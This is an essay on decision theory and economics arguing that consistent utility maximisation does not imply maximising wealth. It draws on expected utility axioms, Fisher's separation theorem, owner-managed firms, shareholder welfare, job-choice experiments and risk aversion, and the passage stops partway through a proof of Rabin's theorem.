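# Does Maximising Utility Mean Maximising Wealth? Consistency and Material Success

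## The question and its terms: utility, wealth and consistency

Utility maximisation is the standard account of rational choice in decision theory and much of economics. An agent, usually a person but sometimes a firm, maximises utility if its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. A utility function gives higher numbers to the outcomes the agent ranks higher. To many newcomers, "maximising utility" suggests profit, and textbook examples about gamblers and investors do little to correct that impression. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, describe a more careful version of this idea, a common presumption among researchers on human judgement that people who break the rules of consistency end up materially worse off. The first idea is that maximising utility means making as much money as possible, and the second is that consistency tends to bring material gain,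 whatever the agent is after. The definitions alone rule out the first, because they don't require an agent to rank outcomes by money.

### Preferences and the axioms

An agent prefers A to B if it takes A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. The basic relation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) is weak preference, which holds when the agent finds B at least as good as A. If the agent also finds A at least as good as B, it is indifferent between them. Otherwise, it strictly prefers B.

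Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. With a finite number of options, these two conditions guarantee a weak kind of utility function, because we can rank the options from worst to best, allowing ties, and assign numbers that increase with rank.

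Completeness is the more doubtful of the two. It looks harmless for choices between investment portfolios, but much less so for a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers deny that a rational agent must rank such options, and require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, adds a practical difficulty. Ranking the ten websites that existed in 1992 took 45 pairwise comparisons, but ranking the billion or so that existed in 2016 would take about 10^18, so nobody could check whether a real agent's preferences over them are complete, let alone transitive.

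Gambles can't be ranked by averaging numbers that show only the order of an agent's preferences. Suppose one gamble gives even odds on outcomes scored 2 and 4, and another gives even odds on outcomes scored 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Rescoring the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3. Scores that can be meaningfully averaged have to be based on the agent's preferences about lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, an agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, Bangkok scores 3/4.

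John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, found conditions under which this procedure always works. They needed two more axioms, both about lotteries:

- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

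People resist continuity when A is death and C is a gain of ten dollars, although most of them would accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The economist Maurice Allais raised a harder problem for independence in the 1950s. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both sides, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400 as well. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, but many theorists do not consider them irrational.

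The theorem itself concerns all lotteries over some finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

where the O's are the possible outcomes and the p's their probabilities. The function is unique up to scale and origin. Anyone may replace u by a·u + b, with a positive, and describe the same preferences, much as one may swap Celsius for Fahrenheit; the three holidays could equally score 1, 4 and 5. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean 4, a program that checks every step mechanically. The live disagreements are over whether people should obey the axioms, and over what the function means.

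### What the function measures

The theorem starts with an agent's preferences and derives the utility function from them. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, notes that economic theory defines utility as the value of a function that represents preferences, so a person's preferences maximise utility by definition. But economists also use the word for a person's good or wellbeing, and slide from one meaning to the other. Kenneth Arrow, whom Broome quotes, recognised the difference in 1951. If we square the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, the same person maximises the expected value of the square root of utility on the new scale, and her behaviour does not change. The original scale is more convenient, but Arrow could find no special ethical significance in it.

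Treating utility as money is also a mistake. Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 account of gambling, like expected utility theory since, allows an agent to prefer $100 for certain to an even chance of $200 or nothing, though both have the same expected money value.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, one can also take utility and probability as basic, which makes "maximise expected utility" an instruction about what to prefer. This goes further than the representation theorem, which, as Gigerenzer notes, prescribes nothing by itself. He finds no normative reading of the axioms in any of the three editions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book; the statistician Leonard Savage attached one to his own axioms in 1954. Even if the instruction is right, it only tells an agent how to pursue values that have already been supplied. The Stanford Encyclopedia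 of Philosophy describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

### An agent that wants to be poor

A short proof shows how much this leaves open. Suppose an agent cares only about its final wealth w, which can be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,000, and has the utility function U(w) = −w. The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, which here is minus its expected wealth.

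The agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms. They are complete because every lottery has a definite expected amount, so the agent can compare any two, and they are transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Independence holds because the expected amount of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected amounts of its parts. If the agent finds B at least as good as A, then B's expected amount is no higher than A's, and when each is mixed with the same lottery C in the same proportions, the mixture containing B still has an expected amount no higher than the other's. Continuity holds because if B ranks between A and C, its expected amount lies between theirs, so some mixture of A and C has the same expected amount as B.

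If this agent has $1,000 and can donate any amount of it, it will donate everything, because keeping it all gives a utility of −1,000, donating $400 gives −600, and donating everything gives 0. The agent is consistent and maximises expected utility, but it ends up with no money. Maximising utility therefore does not imply making as much money as possible.

The theorem works in both directions, so any function on those outcomes, with or without the minus sign, yields preferences that satisfy the axioms. This includes a constant function, which describes an agent with no interest in money. Savage's axioms, which cover agents who must supply their own probabilities, rule out an agent who is indifferent between everything, but they allow the money-hater, who prefers less money to more.

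An obvious objection is that nobody is like the agent in this example. Some critics do think expected utility theory is too permissive about desire, and would limit what an agent may reasonably care about. One such limit, "more money is better than less", would exclude the example. But it would be a new premise about what to want, and the axioms contain no such premise. It would also not establish that maximising utility means maximising wealth, because an agent who prefers more money to less may also care about other things or dislike risk.

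### Three measures of wealth

An agent's wealth is the money value of what it owns, minus what it owes, at a given date. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law*, wealth appears as one of several consequences over which an agent has preferences, next to its state of health. (The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article reports Richard Posner's claim that common-law rules are and ought to be efficient, in the sense of maximising society's willingness to pay; this "wealth maximisation" is a proposed goal for the law, which is a different question.)

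"The most wealth" is ambiguous when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a thousand people have $1,000 each, and each bets it all on a separate draw that pays $20,000 with probability 1/10 and nothing otherwise. Expected wealth, the probability-weighted average, doubles to $2,000. Typical wealth, the median, falls to zero, since about nine in ten lose everything. Realised wealth is what a particular person has after her draw, either $20,000 or nothing. Someone who refuses the bet has $1,000 on all three measures, so whether she did well or badly by refusing depends on which measure we use.

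The measures also differ in how they relate to the axioms. An agent with U(w) = w maximises expected wealth and satisfies all of them, but an agent that always picks the lottery with the highest median can violate independence. Suppose A pays $100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, while B pays $10 for certain. The medians are $0 and $10, so this agent picks B. Now suppose the agent gets its chosen lottery only with probability 0.6, and otherwise gets $100. Choosing A gives a 64% chance of $100 and a median of $100, while choosing B gives a median of $10. The agent therefore switches to A, although independence requires it to stay with B. An agent cannot aim directly at realised wealth, because it has to choose before the draw, but surveys of rich and poor people record realised wealth, which includes the effects of luck.

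### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists describe the gap between being consistent and doing well as one between coherence and correspondence. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, quotes Kenneth Hammond's 1996 definitions of these two standards for human judgement. Coherence research tests whether a judgement is internally consistent, regardless of its accuracy, while correspondence research tests whether it is accurate, even if nobody can justify the process behind it. Hammond thought much of the dispute over human rationality arose because people look incompetent by coherence standards but well adapted by correspondence standards.

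Arkes and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns a 99% probability to HIV not being the cause of AIDS and 1% to its being the cause. These beliefs are coherent. Because of a similar belief, the South African government under Thabo Mbeki delayed a treatment programme, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who assigns 99.9% to HIV being the cause and 1% to its not being the cause has incoherent beliefs, because the probabilities add up to more than one, but is much closer to the truth.

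Arkes and colleagues also extend "correspondence" to cover how healthy, rich or happily married people are. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, objects to this kind of extension. Hammond used the term for the accuracy of judgements, and a preference cannot be accurate or inaccurate in the way a belief can. Polonioli prefers to contrast rule-based rationality, which is whether the agent follows the norms, with goal-based rationality, which is whether it achieves its goals. Dunwoody similarly wants to treat goal attainment as a separate category.

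The objection matters a good deal when the outside measure is money. The agent with U(w) = −w follows every rule and fully achieves its goal, yet it would rank last in wealth. Treating wealth as a sign of good decisions assumes that the agent wanted wealth. That is a fair assumption about most people, up to a point, but it does not follow from consistency.

### Four claims

People who say that consistency leads to wealth may have any of four claims in mind:

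1. Utility maximisers choose whatever brings them the most money.
2. Consistent agents end up richer than inconsistent ones.
3. Inconsistent agents can end up worse off, by their own ranking, than they needed to be.
4. Competition leaves the wealth with consistent agents.

The claim that utility maximisers choose the most money is not true in general, because an agent that hates money can maximise its utility by choosing less. The claim may still hold under added conditions on what the agent wants and what it can buy.

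The claim that consistent agents end up richer compares groups, so testing it requires data, and one eccentric who gives everything away is little evidence against it. Arkes and colleagues reviewed the experimental literature and found little evidence that incoherence is costly, though Gigerenzer, a co-author, warns against treating a lack of evidence for costs as evidence that there are none.

Sure-loss arguments such as the money pump aim to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be made worse off by its own ranking. They concern what could happen if somebody offered the right trades, and leave open how often anybody does. The loss need not be financial. If an agent had circular preferences over goods and also disliked money, someone could exploit it by requiring it to take cash with each trade, and it would end up richer but worse off by its own ranking.

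The claim about competition concerns who in a population ends up with the money over time. It could be true even if no trader tries to make as much money as possible, so long as consistent traders lose less to inconsistent traders than they win from them. Even if every sure-loss argument is sound, the claim could be false, because consistent traders may hold false beliefs or spend their winnings as fast as they make them.

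## Goods other than money, and the conditions under which wealth is maximised

The claim that utility maximisers choose whatever brings them the most money is nearly true in one well-known setting. In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher (1930) imagined a landowner who can farm a piece of land, plant trees on it or mine it. Farming brings in $450 a year for ever. Forestry brings in nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, and $500 a year after that. Mining brings in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until the mine runs out. The owner knows all these figures in advance, and can borrow or lend as much as she likes at 5% interest.

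Fisher compared the three uses by their present value, the sum that someone would have to lend out today, at the going rate, to receive the same payments. At 5%, the mine is worth $9,110, the farm $9,000 and the forest $8,820. The owner should therefore choose the mine, even if she would much prefer a steady income. She can lend out $1,544.50 of the first year's $2,000 and smaller amounts in the following years, then live on the repayments and interest. This gives her $455.50 a year for ever, compared with $450 from farming. If she would rather wait for her money, as with forestry, she can lend out more at the start and eventually draw $516 a year, compared with $500 from the trees.

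Economists call this Fisher's separation theorem, because the owner can separate the choice of investment from the choice of when to spend. It holds for almost any tastes, because the option with the highest present value lets her afford every pattern of spending that the other options allow, with money left over. She only has to prefer more spending to less, which rules out the money-hating agent with U(w) = −w. The option with the highest present value depends on the interest rate. It is the farm at 4½% and the forest at 4%.

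### When borrowing costs more than lending earns

A smaller example shows why the single interest rate matters. Suppose an owner has $100 and can invest $40 in a project that returns $60 next year. At 10% interest, that $60 has a present value of $54.55, so the project adds $14.55 to her present wealth. If she is impatient and wants to spend $90 now, she invests $40, borrows $30 and repays $33 next year, which leaves her $27 instead of the $11 she would have had without the project. If she is patient and spends only $50 now, she invests $40, lends out the other $10 and has $71 next year instead of $55. She gains $16 next year in both cases, so she takes the project whether she is patient or impatient.

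Now suppose that borrowing costs 60% while lending still earns 10%. The table shows what the owner has left next year for three amounts of spending now.

| Spending now | Without the project | With it, borrowing at 10% | With it, borrowing at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $55.00 | $71.00 | $71.00 |
| $90 | $11.00 | $27.00 | $12.00 |
| $95 | $5.50 | $21.50 | $4.00 |

The patient owner never borrows, so the higher rate doesn't affect her. The owner who spends $90 still gains a dollar from the project, but anyone who wants to spend more than $92 now should turn it down. The project no longer has one present value for everybody. At the lending rate, the $60 is worth $54.55 today, more than the project's $40 cost, but at the borrowing rate it is worth only $37.50. Hirshleifer (1958) examined this kind of market in *On the Theory of Optimal Investment Decision*. According to Puu and Ruiz, in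 *Investment decisions reconsidered*, he concluded that choosing by maximum present value does not work there.

Fisher knew his assumption was strong, and called it "a violent one". His counterexample was a person who owns nothing but young forests and can't mortgage them. However valuable the trees will be one day, this person has to sell some or starve. Such people were called "land poor", and they may sensibly choose a use of their land that is worth less but pays sooner. Fisher still thought that business people with good access to loans could, to a large extent, choose by present value and adjust the timing of their income afterwards.

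### Impatience and later savings

Even when the theorem holds, it concerns the owner's wealth at the time she invests. In the example with one interest rate, the patient and impatient owners are both worth $114.55 once they have the project, but a year later the patient owner has $71 and the impatient owner has $27.

The gap can become very large over a longer period. An agent's discount factor, written β, is the weight it gives to utility one year later relative to utility now, so a higher β means more patience. Suppose a household lives off its savings and plans indefinitely ahead. It gets utility ln c from spending c in a year, which means that each doubling of its spending adds the same amount of utility. Its best plan is then to spend a fraction 1 − β of its wealth at the start of each year and lend out the rest at the interest rate r. Its wealth W changes according to

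W(next year) = β(1 + r) × W(this year)

At 10% interest, a household with β = 0.95 sees its wealth grow by 4.5% a year, while one with β = 0.90 sees its wealth shrink by 1% a year. If each starts with $100,000, then after thirty years the patient household has about $375,000 and the impatient one about $74,000. Both households are consistent, and neither has passed up a good investment. The impatient one spent $10,000 in the first year, when the patient one spent $5,000, and it preferred things that way. (What patience does to shares of wealth across a whole market is a further question, because the households' saving then affects the interest rate.)

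Giving works in much the same way. If the owner in the example wants to donate $20, she should still take the project, since it leaves her with more to give or keep. After the donation, she has $94.55. She has maximised the amount she could spend, save or give away, and how much of it stays in her account depends on her preferences.

### Owners who work in their own firms

Fisher counted people as well as land among the instruments that produce income. Unlike land, people have preferences about how they spend their hours.

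The standard textbook defence of profit maximisation assumes that owners care only about what they can buy with the money. *Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green Versus Scitovsky on Profit and Utility Maximization* (Ormazabal, 2005) quotes the version in a leading graduate textbook. An owner with other wealth w and a share θ of the firm's profit can spend at most w + θ × profit. At fixed prices, more profit means that she can afford more, so all the owners will tell the manager to maximise profit, whatever their utility functions are. The proof works under that assumption, but the conclusion no longer follows if an owner also cares about how many people the firm employs or how late she has to stay at the office.

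In 1943, the economist Tibor Scitovsky considered a business owner who chooses between more income and more leisure. In the passages that Ormazabal quotes, he concluded that such an owner maximises profit only if this choice is independent of her income. An owner who wants more time off as she gets richer does not meet this condition.

Suppose that a business earns 120h − h² dollars a week when its owner works h hours, and that nobody else can do her job. Earnings peak at $3,600, when she works 60 hours. But however rich she is, she will give up an hour of leisure for no less than $40, so she stops at 40 hours, when the next hour would bring in only $39. The business then earns $3,200, and its profit after charging $40 an hour for her time is $1,600, the maximum. This owner meets Scitovsky's condition, and an inheritance would not change her hours.

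Another owner of an identical business has 120 waking hours a week and wants to maximise her income multiplied by her free hours. With no other income, she also works 40 hours. If she inherits property that pays $2,700 a week, her best choice is to work 30 hours, which gives her an income of $5,400 and 90 free hours. The business then earns $2,700 a week, and its profit after the same charge of $40 an hour falls to $1,500. Her choices are consistent throughout, even though her firm becomes less profitable as she becomes richer.

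Even the owner who meets Scitovsky's condition doesn't make as much money as she can. She could earn another $400 a week by working 60 hours, but she maximises profit after a charge for her own time.

Ormazabal draws a stronger conclusion, that profit maximisation can't be derived from utility maximisation and that the two conflict. This goes too far, because the owner with the fixed price of $40 maximises profit by maximising an ordinary utility function, income minus $40 for every hour worked. Scitovsky thought that many entrepreneurs would meet his condition, because they treat income as a sign of success and so don't work less as they get richer. This is a psychological claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. According to IESE Insight, Brian McCann and Govert Vroom found that professionally managed businesses compete in ways more closely geared to profit than owner-managed ones do. One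 might expect the opposite, since no hired manager stands between an owner-manager and the money.

A market for management can restore the separation. Thornton, in *Virtual prices and a general theory of the owner operated firm*, shows that utility maximisation implies profit maximisation when perfect markets exist for all goods and inputs, including the owner's time. Suppose the owner in the example who inherited can hire an equally good manager at $40 an hour, and could sell her own time at the same wage. The business should now use 40 hours of management regardless of who supplies them. She works 6¼ hours herself and hires somebody for the other 33¾, which returns the profit to its maximum of $1,600. Her money income, however, falls from $5,400 to $4,550 a week, because she now gives up less money for each hour she takes off.

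Economists have disagreed about what happens to owners who don't have such markets. Thornton's review of the debate lists several authors who concluded that owners must maximise profit to survive long-run competition, and several who concluded that they need not. Thornton attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about markets, technology, preferences and how profit is measured. For example, if a firm covers its bills but pays its owner less than she could earn elsewhere, an accountant may record a profit where an economist would record a loss. Such a firm can carry on for as long as the owner likes running it enough to accept the lower pay.

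### Shareholders who want different things

Most shareholders don't work for the companies they own, so they can ignore their own leisure when deciding what a company should do, but they may still disagree. Hart and Zingales (2017) point out in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that the usual case for maximising market value holds only if markets are complete and each firm is too small to affect prices.

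Completeness matters for the same reason loans mattered to Fisher's landowner. She could ignore the timing of her income because she could trade money in one year for money in another. When income is uncertain, people also need to be able to trade money in one circumstance, such as a drought, for money in another. Suppose nobody sells drought insurance. A farmer who owns shares in a company may then want it to adopt a plan that pays well in dry years, even though another plan would give the shares a higher price. A shareholder who lives in the city would want the higher price. With a full set of insurance markets, both could agree on the plan with the highest value, then trade for money in the circumstances where they want it.

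A firm's power over prices causes disagreement among its shareholders even without uncertainty. Hart and Zingales mention a General Motors shareholder who is also buying a car. To use invented numbers, if she owns a millionth of the company and a $500 price cut would reduce its profit by $100 million, the cut costs her $100 as a shareholder and saves her $500 as a customer. A shareholder who works at the company may likewise prefer high wages to high profits.

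Shareholders may also have ethical aims. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should generally make as much money as they can, within the law and ethical custom, and leave charity to individuals. Hart and Zingales agree with him about plain donations, because shareholders could have donated or kept any dollar of profit that the company gives away. That reasoning doesn't apply when a company earns its profit by doing something that the shareholders can't cheaply undo.

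Hart and Zingales give the example of a company that can earn $100 without polluting, or earn $150 and cause pollution worth $60. They suppose that when shareholders vote, each gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the harm done to other people. She votes for the clean option if

100 > 150 − 60λ

which requires λ to be greater than 5/6. If enough shareholders care that much, the company will choose to make $50 less. Friedman's reply would be to take the $150 and let the shareholders repair the damage. This works if repairs cost less than $50. If they cost $60, the shareholders are left with $90, which is worse than having run a clean company in the first place. Hart and Zingales suggest that Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines may be a real case of this kind, since refusing to sell them might do more good than paying out the profit for shareholders to spend on gun control.

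The owners of a company may not want it to maximise profit, but takeovers can push it to do so anyway. Suppose a company is worth $100 if it is clean and $150 if it is dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the clean company and announces that anyone who refuses to sell will receive less once the bid succeeds. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she sells, even if she would have voted against the bid. Nobody has a similar incentive to buy the dirty company for $150 and clean it up, because it would then be worth only $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They add that American courts have since restricted such offers, and that defences against hostile bids now often force a vote. The asymmetry also depends on their assumption that people get no lasting satisfaction from preventing harm. A rich enough environmentalist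 who did get such satisfaction might buy the dirty company.

The drift makes it risky to infer owners' preferences from companies' actions. A company may maximise its market value because most of its shareholders want it to, or because shares tend to end up with people who want that. *The New Corporate Governance*, a later paper by Hart and Zingales, notes that shareholders have in recent years pressed some companies to take environmental and social actions that may reduce market value.

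### What people give up for other goods

The examples so far show what consistent people might do. Comparing pleasant jobs with unpleasant ones isn't enough to find out how much money real people will give up for other things. Able people tend to get jobs that are both better paid and more agreeable, so the comparison can make it look as though nobody accepts lower pay for good conditions.

The economist Stern avoided this problem by comparing offers made to the same person. He collected data on postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one, and looked at how the salaries offered to each biologist varied with how much science the job allowed. Firms that let their employees publish offered 25% less on average. The relationship remained when Stern left out offers from universities. But it depended on comparing offers made to the same person, as one would expect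 if the firms most committed to science also hire the ablest scientists.

A scientist who knowingly accepts the lower of two offers is choosing less money. Her choice is much stronger evidence than low pay alone that she values something besides money. In *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties*, Diethorn and Marschke (2023) examined whether biomedical PhDs earn less after a postdoc because the skills they acquire there don't match the tasks of their later jobs. Someone in that position may have given up income without getting anything she wanted in return.

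Working hours allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can vary the terms of a job at random. Mas and Pallais (2017) did this in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* while recruiting telephone interviewers for a national call centre. They advertised in 68 metropolitan areas, and about 7,000 applicants took part. Each chose between a Monday-to-Friday, nine-to-five office job and an alternative, such as working from home or having the employer set the schedule at short notice. Mas and Pallais randomly varied the difference in pay between the two. If many applicants pick the office job even when the alternative pays more, we can work out how much the regular hours are worth to them.

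*Putting Price Tags on Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, NBER, 2016) found that the average job applicant would give up 20% of wages to avoid a schedule set by the employer at short notice, and 8% to be able to work from home. Nearly 40% would refuse the employer-set schedule even if it paid 25% more. Applicants mostly disliked the evening and weekend work rather than the unpredictability. Most would pay nothing to choose their own hours, although a minority would pay a good deal. Women, particularly those with young children, would pay more than men to work from home and to avoid employer-set schedules, but the difference was too small to explain any wage gap between the sexes.

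Many applicants weren't paying close attention to the choices, so Mas and Pallais had to correct their figures for this. People who apply to a call centre may also value their evenings differently from surgeons or fishermen. And an average of 20% doesn't mean that employers can cut pay by 20%, because wages also depend on how many workers with unusual tastes are available to fill the jobs. But anyone arguing that people generally choose the best-paid job would have to explain why so many applicants turned down a quarter more pay.

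Some things that people buy in this way are more harmful than a free evening. *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (Alchian and Kessel, 1962) cites Gary Becker's work on employers who knowingly accept a lower return on capital to avoid hiring Black workers. Such an employer may be consistent, because she has a taste for discrimination and spends money to satisfy it.

### Counting everything as wealth

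Somebody might object that all these people are maximising wealth, and that we have measured it too narrowly. The scientist gets $75,000 and the right to publish. If publishing is worth $30,000 to her, her total pay is $105,000, more than the $100,000 she turned down.

It is reasonable to count some goods as wealth at their market value. If a company gives an employee a car that she could sell for $20,000, she is $20,000 richer. Economists do something similar with time. In Thornton's model, an owner's "full income" includes the market value of all her hours, whether she works them or not. In the version with the hired manager, the owner with the inheritance has a full income of $9,100 a week: $2,700 from her property, $1,600 in profit, and 120 hours at $40 each. She maximises it by running the business well. But it would still be $9,100 if she worked every waking hour or none at all, because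 it measures what she could have, while her bank balance depends on what she does with it.

The right to publish is different, because the scientist can't sell it. The $30,000 figure is the largest pay cut she would accept for it, so it depends on her own preferences. A colleague with the same job and the same $75,000 salary might value publishing at only $5,000, for a total of $80,000. The two can afford the same house, but the scientist counts as $25,000 a year richer. If we price every good this way, an agent's total "wealth" rises whenever she gets something she prefers, so it is just another utility function, expressed in dollars. Utility maximisers then maximise wealth by definition, which implies nothing about how much money they have.

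Alchian and Kessel did not need the redefinition. In their view, to call someone a utility maximiser is to say little more than that she chooses consistently, and wealth maximisation is a special case that works well enough when only money is at stake. To make predictions, an economist has to state which goods people want and what each costs. Alchian and Kessel applied this to regulated monopolies. If a regulator caps a firm's profits, its managers give up very little by spending the excess on lavish offices, congenial staff and shorter hours, so we should expect more of these than in competitive firms, even if the managers' tastes are the same and only the price differs.

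This prediction depends on counting money separately from comfort. If an economist includes the office carpets in the managers' wealth, at whatever value the managers place on them, the economist can no longer say that the managers gave up wealth to get them. By the same method, an agent that wants to be poor would be wealthiest after giving away all its money.

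## Risk aversion: giving up expected money for safety

An agent who wants nothing but money may still turn down the option with the most expected money. The classic example is a game in which Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes up on the first toss, two ducats if it first comes up on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The game ends on the first toss with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 1/4 and on the third with probability 1/8, so Paul's expected winnings are

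½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum is infinite. If Paul wanted to maximise his expected wealth, he would give everything he owns to play one game, even though three times out of four he would win no more than two ducats.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem with a die in a 1713 letter, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it to a coin in 1728. The game is named after the St Petersburg journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel published his answer in 1738, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954).

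### Bernoulli's answer

Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that will pay either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000 ducats, although its expected value is 10,000, and a rich man would be sensible to buy it at that price. Bernoulli concluded that the value of a gamble depends on how much utility the money would bring to the person who holds the gamble. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns, so one ducat matters as much to someone with 100 ducats as ten do to someone with 1,000. Adding up these small gains in utility gives a logarithm, u(w) = ln w, where w is total wealth.

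With this utility function, Peter's game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, four to someone with a hundred and six to someone with a thousand. Only a person with an enormous fortune should pay twenty ducats. Cramer had already tried the square root instead of the logarithm and got 2.9 ducats.

The game is weaker evidence against maximising expected money than it looks, because no real Peter could pay the largest prizes. Cramer also calculated that if winnings above 2^24 ducats (nearly 17 million) add no further value, the game's expected value is only 13 ducats. He had in mind a limit on how much money anyone can enjoy, but the result is the same if Peter has only 2^24 ducats. The poor man's lottery ticket is stronger evidence, because a lottery could pay its prize of 20,000 ducats.

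### From a concave curve to risk aversion

The logarithm is concave, so each extra ducat adds less utility than the one before. Suppose a player with 100 ducats stakes 50 on a fair coin. Losing would leave her with 50 ducats and lower her utility by ln 2, or about 0.69, while winning would leave her with 150 and raise it by only ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The bet leaves her expected wealth at 100 ducats but lowers her expected utility, so she refuses it.

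The same reasoning works for any concave function. By definition, u is concave if, for any two amounts a and b and any probability p,

u(pa + (1 − p)b) ≥ p·u(a) + (1 − p)·u(b)

The left side is the utility of getting the gamble's expected amount for certain, and the right side is the expected utility of the gamble. An agent with concave utility therefore never prefers a gamble to a sure sum equal to its expected value, and if the curve bends everywhere, she strictly prefers the sure sum. For a gamble with more than two prizes, we can replace any two of them with their probability-weighted average, which by the inequality never lowers expected utility. Repeating this leaves a single amount, the expected value of the original gamble.

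The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum the agent ranks equal to it. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent, or how much expected money the agent would give up to avoid the risk. For the player with 100 ducats, the certainty equivalent of taking the bet is √(50 × 150), or about 86.6 ducats, so the risk premium is 13.4. If she had started with 200 ducats, the premium for the same stake would have been only about 6.4.

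### Paying for insurance

Suppose a homeowner has $100,000, including a house worth $90,000, and there is a 1% chance that the house will burn down this year. Her expected loss is $900. With logarithmic utility, her expected utility without insurance is

0.99 × ln 100,000 + 0.01 × ln 10,000 = ln 97,724

Her certainty equivalent is therefore $97,724, and she will pay up to about $2,276 for full insurance. At that price, she gives up $1,376 in expected money. She violates none of the axioms, and she isn't paying for peace of mind, because her utility depends only on her wealth at the end of the year.

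If the policy costs $2,000, she ends the year with $98,000 whatever happens. An uninsured neighbour in the same position has an expected wealth of $99,100 and a median of $100,000. Among a thousand households of each kind, the uninsured would probably have higher mean and median wealth, but about ten of them would be reduced to $10,000. The homeowner knows this in advance and still prefers to be insured.

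She would pay much less if she were richer. With $1,000,000 and the same house, she would pay at most $943, only $43 more than the expected loss. This difference between richer and poorer people lets both sides gain from insurance. Bernoulli's example was a merchant waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 roubles on a route where five ships in a hundred are lost. Insurance costs 800 roubles. The merchant should insure if he has less than 5,043 roubles besides the cargo, and another person with logarithmic utility should be willing to sell him the policy if she has more than 14,243 roubles. The sale transfers 300 roubles in expected money from the merchant to the seller.

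People can sometimes reduce risk without giving up expected money. Bernoulli also considered a merchant who owns 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats' worth of goods abroad, and one ship in ten sinks. The expected value of the goods that arrive is 7,200 ducats whether he uses one ship or two. But sending everything in one ship is worth 6,751 ducats to him, and splitting it between two is worth 7,033. If the second ship costs nothing extra, a merchant who cared only about expected wealth would be indifferent between the two plans.

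### Paying for risk

A consistent agent may also give up expected money to take a risk. Suppose an agent has $1,000 and the utility function U(w) = w², which is convex, meaning that each extra dollar adds more utility than the one before. A $10 lottery ticket offers a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000. It pays out $5 on average, so buying it reduces the agent's expected wealth to $995. Its expected utility, however, rises from 1,000,000 to

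0.999 × 990² + 0.001 × 5,990² = 1,015,000

The agent buys the ticket. The certainty equivalent is now about $1,007, more than the agent had before, and the risk premium is negative. The axioms also permit a utility curve that is concave over some amounts and convex over others, so one person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

### Rabin's theorem

Refusals of small bets are harder to explain this way. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance, so a person with concave utility should come close to maximising expected money when a bet is small compared with her wealth. For example, anyone with logarithmic utility and more than $1,100 should accept an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. But many people say they would refuse this bet, and participants in experiments often turn down small favourable gambles.

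In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that such refusals have extreme consequences if they come from a concave utility function over total wealth. *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2017) gives one of his best-known examples. Suppose someone would refuse the bet at every level of wealth between $100 and $300,000. Then, if she has $290,000, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million. If she would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, however high, no prize would be large enough to make her accept an even chance of losing $1,000.

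Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simpler proof with a slightly weaker result. Write u′(w) for marginal utility, the extra utility per extra dollar at wealth w. If the agent refuses the bet at w, the possible gain adds no more utility than the possible loss takes away:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

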